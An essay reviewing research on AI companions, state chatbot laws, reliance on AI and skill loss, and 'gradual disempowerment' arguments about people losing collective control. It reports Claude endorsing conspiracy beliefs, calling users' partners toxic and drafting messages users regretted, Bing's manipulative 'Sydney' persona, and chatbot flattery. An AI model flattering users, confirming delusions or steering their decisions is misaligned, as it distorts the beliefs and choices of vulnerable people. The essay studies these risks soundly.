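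Some evidence counts against the gap-filling hypothesis, which predicts that AI companions benefit people with few social ties. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower wellbeing. But they may have confided in a chatbot because they were already unhappy, and only a trial among isolated people could settle whether doing so helps them.

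Such a trial would also have to follow their families. An old man's children may visit less often if they know he has something to talk to, and a council may cut its visiting service for the same reason. The companion might then leave him worse off, even if he enjoys every conversation with it.

### Can a relationship with AI be a real one?

Some people would object to AI companions even if the companions made everyone less lonely. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments about AI made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. The guests disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts when they discussed jobs and human extinction. Differences over values and what counts as genuine connection played a much larger part in their disagreements about relationships.

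Their example is Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Huberman does not dispute that Replika's users report less loneliness, but he questions whether feeling better thanks to an artificial partner is the good that people want from a relationship. A trial of the kind described above could not settle that question.

Defenders of AI companions can reply that a relationship consists of what happens in it. If someone listens, remembers and responds with care, and the other person feels understood, it may seem arbitrary to call the relationship fake because of what the listener is made of. People also rely on relationships that are far from equal, such as those with therapists.

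A therapist can be moved by what a patient tells her, or decide that she no longer wants to treat him. A friend gives up an evening he could have spent elsewhere, which is part of why the evening means something. An AI companion gives up nothing to spend time with a user, and if it isn't someone who can benefit from the user's kindness, the user can't matter to it. A user who wants to be loved, and not only to feel loved, would then be mistaken in thinking that the companion loves them.

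This objection would weaken if AI systems turned out to be conscious. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, four weeks with a warm, relationship-seeking model raised participants' agreement that AI really is conscious by about 5 points out of 100, although most still didn't believe it. A conscious companion would raise a different problem, because a company would have designed it to be devoted to whoever pays for the subscription.

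### What the law requires of companion chatbots

Several American states now regulate AI companions. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). At the start of every interaction and every three hours after that, operators must tell users that the companion is not human, as Knobbe Martens' *State Spotlight* explains. They must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, which includes referring the user to a crisis service. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day.

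California's law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, but it exempts video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. The law has similar rules on disclosure and suicide, and it also requires operators to file annual reports from July 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes SB 243 as the first such law with specific protections for minors. Connecticut has required operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts since 1 October 2026, according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*.

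In March 2026, Washington and Oregon passed laws that extended regulation to the design of chatbots and how companions keep people engaged (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). Washington's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, restricts manipulative techniques aimed at minors, such as imitating a romantic partner or asking for gifts to keep the relationship going (IAPP, *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate*).

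These rules address the most urgent dangers, which are deception, suicide and the exploitation of children, but they would do less to keep AI from taking the place of other people. A reminder that a chatbot isn't human probably won't protect anyone from flattery, since Cheng and colleagues found that flattering advice had much the same effect whether people thought it came from a person or an AI. A reminder also wouldn't make much difference to someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of ringing her mother, because she already knows it is a machine.

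## Does relying on AI weaken people's own judgement?

Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe has delegated a task. If she does this for years, she may also lose the skill of cooking without instructions. She can still live as she wants in either case. But suppose she asks ChatGPT whether to forgive her sister, follows its advice and sends the message it wrote. If she would have decided differently after thinking it over, she has acted against her own values, even though she can think and write as well as ever.

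*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines situational disempowerment as the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The paper gives the example of a man deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince him that the forest is only scrubland, pressure him to put economic needs above wildlife when he cares more about wildlife, or draft a public comment that misstates his view.

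By this definition, losing a skill is often harmless. Sharma and colleagues do not consider someone disempowered if she can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. A lost skill matters only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, to sense what she values or to act on those values. This seems right for individuals, but a ship still needs someone on board who can navigate without GPS if it fails.

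### What people hand over to Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model first filtered out purely technical requests and other conversations it judged irrelevant, about 93% of the total. Claude Opus 4.5 then gave the rest separate ratings, from none to severe, for their potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. The ratings don't show whether any distortion occurred.

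The paper puts severe potential for reality distortion at 0.076% of conversations, and the other two kinds at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Anthropic's own summary of the study gives more detailed rates:

| Kind of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
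| Value judgement | The user relies on the AI to decide what is right and wrong | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in several parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion at the same rate.

The potential for distortion also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for around 40% of all conversations.

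In the severe cases, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. It wrote complete romantic messages, including emojis, and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. It treated technical glitches as proof that someone was spying on the user. Claude rarely needed to pressure users, because they kept asking what to do and whether they were right, and seldom disagreed with the answer. Distortion was more likely when users were in crisis, emotionally attached to Claude or dependent on it.

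### Potential and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. A doctor controls the patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about her health, but this harms her only if the doctor acts against her interests. Similarly, a conversation with severe potential may have done no harm.

They therefore also looked for signs that users had adopted false beliefs or acted against their values. They found these signs in 0.048% of conversations for reality distortion and 0.018% for action distortion, but none for value judgements. Some users ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

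The true rates are probably higher, since few people go back to a chatbot to report that its advice ruined their relationship. But people also regret messages they wrote themselves, and friends can be just as quick to call someone's partner toxic. Without a comparison group, the study can't show how much worse off Claude made these users.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Approval was below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

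This matters because AI companies use people's preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict the answers people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude and had the preference model choose the best of up to 32 replies to each. The replies it chose were about as disempowering as Claude's usual ones. So training on such choices might not make the problem worse, but it wouldn't solve it.

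Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have made fewer ordinary mistakes for people to complain about, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of those they rated. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which explanation was correct.

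Anthropic was studying its own product, and it used one version of Claude to rate others. If Claude wrongly rates a belief as plausible, it may miss the harm in endorsing it. One person checked 350 of the ratings, from 50 conversations. Claude's rating matched that person's 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time, so many "severe" cases could still be rated "moderate", or the reverse. The results are not favorable to Anthropic, though, and outsiders could not have studied these conversations without its help. The researchers published their rating instructions, so other companies could repeat the study on their own chatbots.

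Each conversation also captures only one moment, so the study shows people handing over decisions but not whether they gradually become less able to make them.

### Do professionals lose skills?

The clearest evidence that AI can weaken a skill comes from medicine, but there is little of it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors get worse at working without AI once they are used to it.

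Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help detect growths in the bowel. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they still did without AI. They therefore detected adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 16 to 105).

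HMP Global Learning Network reports that the fall in detection remained after the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex. But they didn't assign AI at random, so the season or differences between patients could have contributed. Detection fell most at the centres that had started with the highest rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are susceptible, but it would also happen if those centres had had an unusually good three months beforehand.

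AI may even help doctors who are still learning. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on their own, but the study included only six doctors.

Professionals may also do worse work while using AI. The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes a ten-week trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Researchers gave about half the teachers, chosen at random, an AI assistant, which they mostly used to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. These teachers' pupils found lessons less interesting and enjoyable. Their exam results did not change on average, but results fell among pupils whose teachers had the worst-performing classes before the trial.

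Alp Sungu, who led the study, suspects that strong teachers revise what the AI produces and weak ones use it unchanged, but nobody observed the lessons. The other teachers could also use AI tools of their own choosing. The trial suggests that delegating to AI can lower the quality of teaching, but it didn't test whether the teachers had become less skilled.

### Do students learn less?

Students may never acquire the skill in the first place. The Hechinger Report's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* (2024) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania with nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with ChatGPT, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with no AI.

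Students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later test without it. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more and scored about the same on the test as those without AI. ChatGPT was right only half the time, so its mistakes may have contributed to the lower scores. Today's models would make far fewer mistakes, but students often just asked for the answer, and a more accurate model wouldn't prevent that. Both groups also misjudged how much they had learned. Those with ordinary ChatGPT didn't think it had held them back, and those with the hint-giving version thought they had done better on the test.

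A much larger study in China points in the same direction. IBTimes UK's *Major Study Reveals 20% Exam Score Drop Among Students* reports that among 26,811 pupils, those who used AI scored 18% higher on homework and 20% lower on exams than those who didn't. Pupils who used AI but spent as long on their homework as non-users lost comparatively little. The pupils chose whether to use AI, so other differences between them might explain part of the gap.

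Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) describes a randomised trial at the University of Maryland in which Liu and colleagues gave some classes an AI study assistant for a semester. According to Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian report on the trial, final grades were 4.12 points lower out of 100 in classes with the assistant than in other classes on the same course. Across the whole sample of 2,379 students and 30 instructors, grades were 2.88 points lower with the assistant, a difference that could have been due to chance.

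Fewer than 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. If they accounted for the whole 4.12-point drop, each would have lost about 28 points, which is hard to believe. The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, suggests that offering the assistant signalled that AI was acceptable, so students turned to other chatbots. Students in these classes may also have gone to office hours less. Of students' requests to the assistant, 73.8% were for direct answers, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work.

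Other trials have found that AI helps students learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that access to AI raised test scores, though part of the gain faded. It also pools 14 other studies and finds an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found gains when instructors built AI tools to address problems in their own classes, such as too little guided practice.

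Some studies find that AI has little effect on learning. *One Click Away*, a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee schools, tested an AI tutor that coached pupils without giving answers. The tutor produced small gains in mathematics, similar to those from the same practice software without it. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students on a course in mathematical proof got better homework marks with AI but did no better in an exam taken without it.

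So AI does not inevitably make students learn less. It seems to harm learning mainly when students let it do the work they were supposed to learn from. Homework marks don't reliably show whether this is happening, because in several of the studies they rose while exam results did not.

### Where would future experts come from?

Junior employees learn partly by doing simple work that senior colleagues check. Employers pay for this because they need the work done. If AI does that work more cheaply, training juniors becomes a pure expense, and a firm may cut it without deciding that it needs fewer experts.

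*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how this could happen in five steps. AI produces work that looks as good as an employee's. Managers conclude that it has replaced the employee's abilities as well as her output. They hire fewer people and rely more on outside AI providers. The remaining staff spend more time checking AI's work, unwritten knowledge disappears, and fewer juniors learn the job. As more firms do the same, whole industries become less able to cope when something goes wrong. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith, because the accounts don't show the losses as immediately as the savings.

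When a firm hires fewer juniors, it can take years for the number of senior staff to fall. Suppose a firm has 30 senior accountants and two leave each year. It hires eight juniors a year, and two of the eight become seniors after five years of training, so the number of seniors stays at 30. If the firm starts hiring only two juniors a year, it will still have 30 seniors five years later, because the juniors it hired earlier are still finishing their training. After that, it gains one senior every two years while losing two every year. Fifteen years after the cut, it has 15 seniors left.

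Rohde's paper makes a conceptual argument without new data and draws mainly on software development. Payroll evidence that firms are hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI fits the first part of the process the paper describes, but there is no direct evidence yet that this has caused a shortage of experts. Firms could also pay for training separately, as airlines do with flight simulators.

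A more serious objection is that AI may learn to do the seniors' work before the shortage arrives. Rohde's argument assumes that firms will still need human experts, but if AI could fully replace them, firms would no longer need them to produce the work. The firm in the example could then lose all 30 accountants and still produce accounts, but nobody there would be able to tell whether the accounts were right.

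### When is it rational to defer to AI?

If AI gives better answers than people do, following its advice may look like good judgement, not a loss of it. Suppose a woman answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, an AI does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on about 34, with the AI right on 27 and the woman right on 7. If she always trusts herself, she will get 20 fewer answers right than if she always trusts the AI. Overruling the AI helps her only if she can tell when she is more likely to be right than it is.

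This is a strong argument for deferring on matters of fact, as people already do with doctors and weather forecasts. But it holds only if she knows how reliable the AI is. People can easily check a forecast against the next day's weather, but advice to leave a partner is much harder to check because nobody sees what would have happened if she had stayed.

Even experts can misjudge how much AI is helping them. Rohde cites a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown itself may be out of date.

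Flattery makes checking even harder. If a chatbot tells nine in ten users that they are right, whether or not they are, its agreement is not evidence that they are right. Yet some users in Sharma and colleagues' study treated each new confirmation as further proof that someone was persecuting them.

People who defer to AI don't have to check it themselves, just as most patients rely on examiners and other doctors to judge their doctor's work. Independent experts could test AI, and some tests need little expertise, since anyone can see which chess program wins. Other tests need the skills that AI might erode. A laboratory can examine a growth that a doctor has removed, but a growth that both the AI and the doctor miss may not be found until it has become cancer. Deferring to AI therefore gets riskier as fewer people can find what it has missed.

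The argument from accuracy also fails when the right choice depends on what a person values. Suppose someone must choose between a secure job and one that pays more. In Sharma and colleagues' rating scheme, an AI that recommends the secure job because the user said he values stability applies the user's own values. An AI that recommends the other job because it pays more assumes money should come first, which he may never have agreed to, so its advice could be bad for him even if all its facts are right.

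One argument for deferring to AI is that it might come to know people's values better than they do. It could remember everything someone had regretted and predict which job he would be glad to have taken. Sharma and colleagues suggest that models which remember a user's values could cause less distortion. Such memory would help someone who has settled values but finds them hard to apply. It would help less if he hasn't yet worked out how much money matters to him, because there may be no definite preference for the AI to predict. The AI's advice could also shape the preference it is meant to predict.

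People can reasonably defer on values too. Sharma and colleagues accept that children follow their parents' guidance and that adults sometimes choose to put themselves under someone else's authority. A religious believer who follows her priest's advice may be living as she thinks she should, but she can normally question the advice and stop following it. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar view from a workshop of education researchers. They thought people need to know when to trust, challenge or override AI, and should practise this where little is at stake. A teenager who takes every decision to a chatbot gets little of that practice. If she has never learned to decide for herself, it would be odd to say she had chosen to defer.

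## Could people lose collective control once institutions no longer need them?

People who think for themselves and make their own decisions still can't set a tax rate or stop a war alone. They influence such things together, by voting, striking, protesting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people have this influence largely because companies and governments need them, and that they could lose it permanently if AI replaced them, even if no AI rebelled or wanted power.

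Gradual disempowerment is their name for the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the parts people played in them. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep it that way partly on purpose, for example by voting, and partly just by being needed. A government that lives on taxes has a reason to keep its taxpayers healthy and educated, whatever its leaders think of them.
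3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, such as addictive products, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one area spreads to the others, since money buys political influence and laws decide who makes money.
6. If all of them drift away from people's interests at once, people could end up unable to influence them at all, or even to feed themselves.

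The argument depends mostly on the claim that being needed protects people. This claim is hard to test because no society has ever managed without human workers. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the argument assumes institutions serve people well enough today to correct their own mistakes. David Manheim, commenting on GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), complains that nobody has properly defined the control that people are supposed to lose.

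Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about people losing their collective influence over governments, which have to worry about what millions of people might do together. Individual control is a separate matter, and Manheim has a point that most people have little of it to lose, since one vote almost never decides a national election.

### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour, according to Kulveit and colleagues. People make the goods that others buy, and they can buy goods themselves because they are paid for useful work. If AI did all the work, wages would shrink as a share of the economy, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. People could also no longer pressure a harmful industry by refusing to work for it, because it could use AI instead.

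People at the top of institutions could lose influence too. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical case in which a company's board overrules its AI and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. After that, a board would probably stop overruling the AI, even though it still had the right to.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well but no longer decide what the economy produces. For example, if people's total income tripled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share of all spending would fall from 70% to about 2%. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

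David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, thinks relative disempowerment could last a long time before it became absolute. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he imagined a small community living in luxury on an acre of land. Once land or power became scarce, others might see this as criminally decadent, because the same resources could run millions of simulated beings.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed critique of the paper, objects that people would still own the AI even if they earned no wages, so all the income would go to human owners as profit. If AI systems somehow earned wages, competition between cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. On this view, some people would lose badly to others, but humanity as a whole would keep control of the economy.

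Duvenaud replies with a comparison to English aristocrats, who owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs before the Industrial Revolution, yet largely missed out on the wealth it created. He admits to Wiblin that he has no decisive argument against the possibility that people could collect some small income from the machine economy forever.

The comparison fits shareholders in AI companies less well, because they own the new source of wealth, while the aristocrats owned land rather than factories. Someone whose only asset is a house is in much the same position as the aristocrats, but without their connections.

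### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of ideas and habits that compete to spread from person to person. Some spread because they help people, as recipes do, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now, even harmful ones have depended on living people to spread, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. This limit would disappear if AI systems could invent ideas, spread them and act on them without people.

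One small early example dates from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile and manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became part of later models' training data. Llama 3.1, another company's model, fell into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues accept that Sydney did little harm. It also spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it is hardly a case of culture spreading without people.

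Relative disempowerment in culture might resemble the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. Under absolute disempowerment, people would no longer understand or benefit from most of the culture around them, and some of it might lead them to act against their own interests.

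*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that the need to keep people productive has limited how harmful cultures can become, and that AI could remove this limit. But it argues that people with money would still choose what to watch and read. Those who chose badly would visibly do worse, and others would copy the people who were flourishing.

This may work for harms people can see. It would work less well for flattery, since more people in experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues chose to continue with a flattering chatbot than with a neutral or challenging one. The objection also assumes that most people would still have money to spend.

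### The state

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and run offices. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need drove states to become more responsive to their people. States had reason to build schools if they wanted skilled workers, and to extend political rights if they wanted a motivated army. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd that might include their relatives.

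AI could do all these jobs, generating the income that the state taxes, watching the population and operating the weapons. At first this might look like good government, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones. Anyone reviewing its work might need more AI to do so. Protest would lose much of its force if the police could predict and stop it. These changes would amount to relative disempowerment, while at the absolute extreme the state would treat people as a security risk to manage.

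Duvenaud adds a more immediate reason for governments to restrict freedom, which is that unemployment could make people more effective activists. Most people today are too busy working to block roads all day. He told Wiblin that if 30% or 40% of the population had all day free, a government that allowed as much disruption as it does now might collapse. The government would also no longer need people to move about freely to get to work.

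All of this is prediction. Governments already use AI for surveillance, but no government has yet replaced its taxpayers, soldiers and officials with machines.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that ordinary citizens could lose power in this way, but questions how leaders would lose theirs. If AI did what its owners wanted, presidents and the heads of AI companies could ask it whether their policies would end in disaster. There are few of them, and they would have strong reason to make a deal with one another. The essay puts extreme concentration of power, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, at about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to AI that works as intended. That estimate is a guess, but *Gradual Disempowerment* does say little about how leaders would lose control against their will.

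Without a say in their government, most people would lose their agency whether a few billionaires ran it or nobody did. The difference does matter for prevention, because laws against concentrated ownership would do little about competition that even the winners can't stop.

### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which voters might restrain the state, and the state might restrain companies, can also spread harm. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies could likewise spend their profits on lobbying for laws that let them replace more people, which would increase their profits and leave their opponents with less to spend.

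A remedy in one area can also strain another further. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they become dependent on it at a time when it needs them less and less. If it protects them from manipulative AI by controlling what they may read, it gains power over how they see the world. Giving voters more direct power would help only as long as nobody was manipulating them.

*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* criticizes discussions of the problem for going in a circle. Someone who hears that people may lose economic power says the state will redistribute income. When told that the state may stop caring about people, they put their trust in culture and democratic institutions, and when those look unreliable, they suggest an economic solution. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but AI would weaken people's position in the economy, the state and culture at the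 same time.

This is a good reply to anyone who relies on a single safeguard, but it doesn't show that all the safeguards would fail together. Many governments eventually restricted smoking and tobacco advertising despite the industry's money. But they did so under pressure from voters, doctors and courts, all of whom the state needed.

### Evidence from oil states

Oil states are the closest thing to a test of this, because their governments can collect money without most of their citizens earning it. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and stay poorer is known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect income from AI to have a similar effect, because governments and companies that make their money from AI would get no return on educating people or keeping them healthy. Parents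 might still want human teachers, but nobody in power would have an economic reason to pay for schools. Kulveit makes the same comparison in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, saying that oil states tend to be authoritarian because they don't rely on most of their citizens for taxes.

But oil states vary widely. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned just over $8,000 per person from natural resources from 1995 to 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

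Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, close to the share that the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets from mining. According to figures Drago and Laine cite, Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 per inhabitant, while nearly three quarters of people in the Congo lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. A government's dependence on resource income is therefore, by itself, a very poor guide to how it treats its people.

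Drago and Laine think institutions explain much of the difference. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service and little corruption, long before it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay objects that Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove anything about institutions. The objection is fair, and the study of countries before and after they found oil is better evidence. Economists also dispute whether resources hold back the rest of the economy. Frankel (2026) writes in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse* that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support the claim that oil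 and gas necessarily crowd out manufacturing.

The evidence offers some hope for countries that are already solid democracies when AI income arrives. But Norway's government still collects most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and ministries. If AI could replace people in every task, the government would no longer need them for revenue or staff. Unlike oil, AI also doesn't run out, so a government living on AI income would never have to prepare to need its workers again, as Saudi Arabia is doing now.

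Oman's example is even less reassuring. Eibl and Hertog found that autocrats in the Gulf, including Oman's, built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that people could still pose such a threat against AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones.

### Would redistribution be enough?

Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every adult $3,000 a month. People can live on this, but they have nothing to withhold, unlike workers, who can cost their employer money by going on strike. The government can also threaten to stop payments to people who protest. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that redistribution would make people even more dependent on the state treating them well.

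Duvenaud also worries about conflict between the recipients. When people earn their own living, one person's success rarely harms another. If everyone lives on a fixed fund, a larger payment to one group leaves less for the rest, so each group has a reason to argue that the others deserve less. He compares the groups to baby birds cheeping for the same food, though he accepts Wiblin's point that they could also campaign together for a bigger fund.

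Pensioners seem to be a counterexample. They no longer work and often live on state payments, yet governments in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. This is good evidence that people can keep political power after they stop being productive, provided they can vote. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a largely sympathetic review of the paper, also doubts that paying taxes is crucial to having political representation. Many citizens already vote without paying income tax.

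However, pensioners live in a society that still runs on human work. The workers who pay for their pensions have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and a government that cheated pensioners would anger workers it depends on. If nobody worked, nobody would have that leverage to protect pensioners. So pensioners show that individuals can be safe without being needed, but not that a whole population can.

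### Owning a share of the AI economy

Giving people assets instead of payments is one way to make them less dependent on the state. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that the government could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have their own income, and the state wouldn't have to decide every year whether to support them.

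At a 3% return, $300,000 in Norway's fund would yield $9,000 a year, which would be useful extra income but not enough to live on in Norway. Returns might be far higher if AI automated the economy.

Without such a policy, ownership would probably be very unequal. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares at all. Poorer people who have any wealth mostly have it in their homes, which would earn little from automation. If nearly all income came from capital, the coefficient for income might rise to about 0.95. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

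Inequality would then keep growing, because rich people tend to save more and earn higher returns. Suppose one family has $1 million, earns 10% a year and reinvests all of it, while another has $100,000, earns 7% and spends 3% of its wealth each year. Over 30 years, the first family would go from 10 times as rich as the second to about 54 times as rich. In the past, capital growth helped limit such gaps by lowering returns and raising wages, but it would no longer do so under full automation.

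Trammell and Patel therefore think that a steep tax on capital, agreed between countries, would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. A single country would struggle to impose one alone. If capital grows by 5% a year, an investor who puts all new money into a lower-tax country needs around a decade to hold twice as much there as in the higher-tax country. If it grows by 100% a year, she needs at most one year. The country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow all the others combined and could ignore their sanctions.

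In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), Albrecht disputes both the forecast that labour's share of income will fall to zero and the proposed remedy of taxing capital. For the share to fall that far, he argues, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people, or capital must grow without limit relative to labour. The second condition requires returns to stay high enough forever to cover both what savers demand, perhaps 3–5% a year, and the value machines lose as they wear out. Rapid progress makes that harder, because each new generation of AI makes the last one obsolete. He thinks capital's share could rise to 60% or 70% and then stop. As long as production still requires both people and machines, a tax on capital leaves workers with fewer machines and therefore lower wages.

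This is a serious warning against introducing the tax too early, but a weaker objection to planning for full substitution. A government would have to judge which of these situations it was in, and a mistake in either direction would do considerable harm.

Even widespread ownership has to be enforced. Shares are worth nothing if the courts stop recognising them, and under full substitution neither the courts nor the police would need shareholders' help. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive this. They suggest that people may have power because they can destroy things, as well as because they are needed to produce them, and that a society could deliberately keep enough of this destructive power in many hands to give people a say in its laws. They compare this deliberate effort to going to the gym once work no longer keeps people fit. But they don't explain how to give millions of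 people enough destructive power to be taken seriously without some of them using it.

### Could loyal AI defend people's interests?

If everyone had an AI that was loyal to them and smarter than any politician, that AI could read every bill, spot every threat to their interests and negotiate on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list such AI delegates among the possible remedies.

In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one co-author doubts that AI delegates would be enough. The co-author imagines several small states in an arms race, each with a superhuman AI diplomat. All the states would be better off disarming, but the diplomats might compete to make threats they couldn't take back, and a weaker state might refuse a complicated deal for fear of losing power under it later. The co-author isn't sure of this, and says it depends on whether such problems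 get easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes smarter together.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* generally predicts that AI will make deals easier, but describes one obstacle. Before one country's AI could trust another's, it might have to inspect all of the other AI's code and training data for hidden instructions. The other country might refuse, because the inspecting AI could leak that country's secrets. The two countries would then fail to reach an agreement they both wanted, even though each had a perfectly loyal AI.

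It is also unclear whom an AI would be loyal to. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* points out that the most capable systems will probably come from powerful companies or governments, not individuals. A company may sell a customer an assistant that helps her with everything except opposing the company. Giving everyone an AI loyal to them would already require a large shift of power towards individuals.

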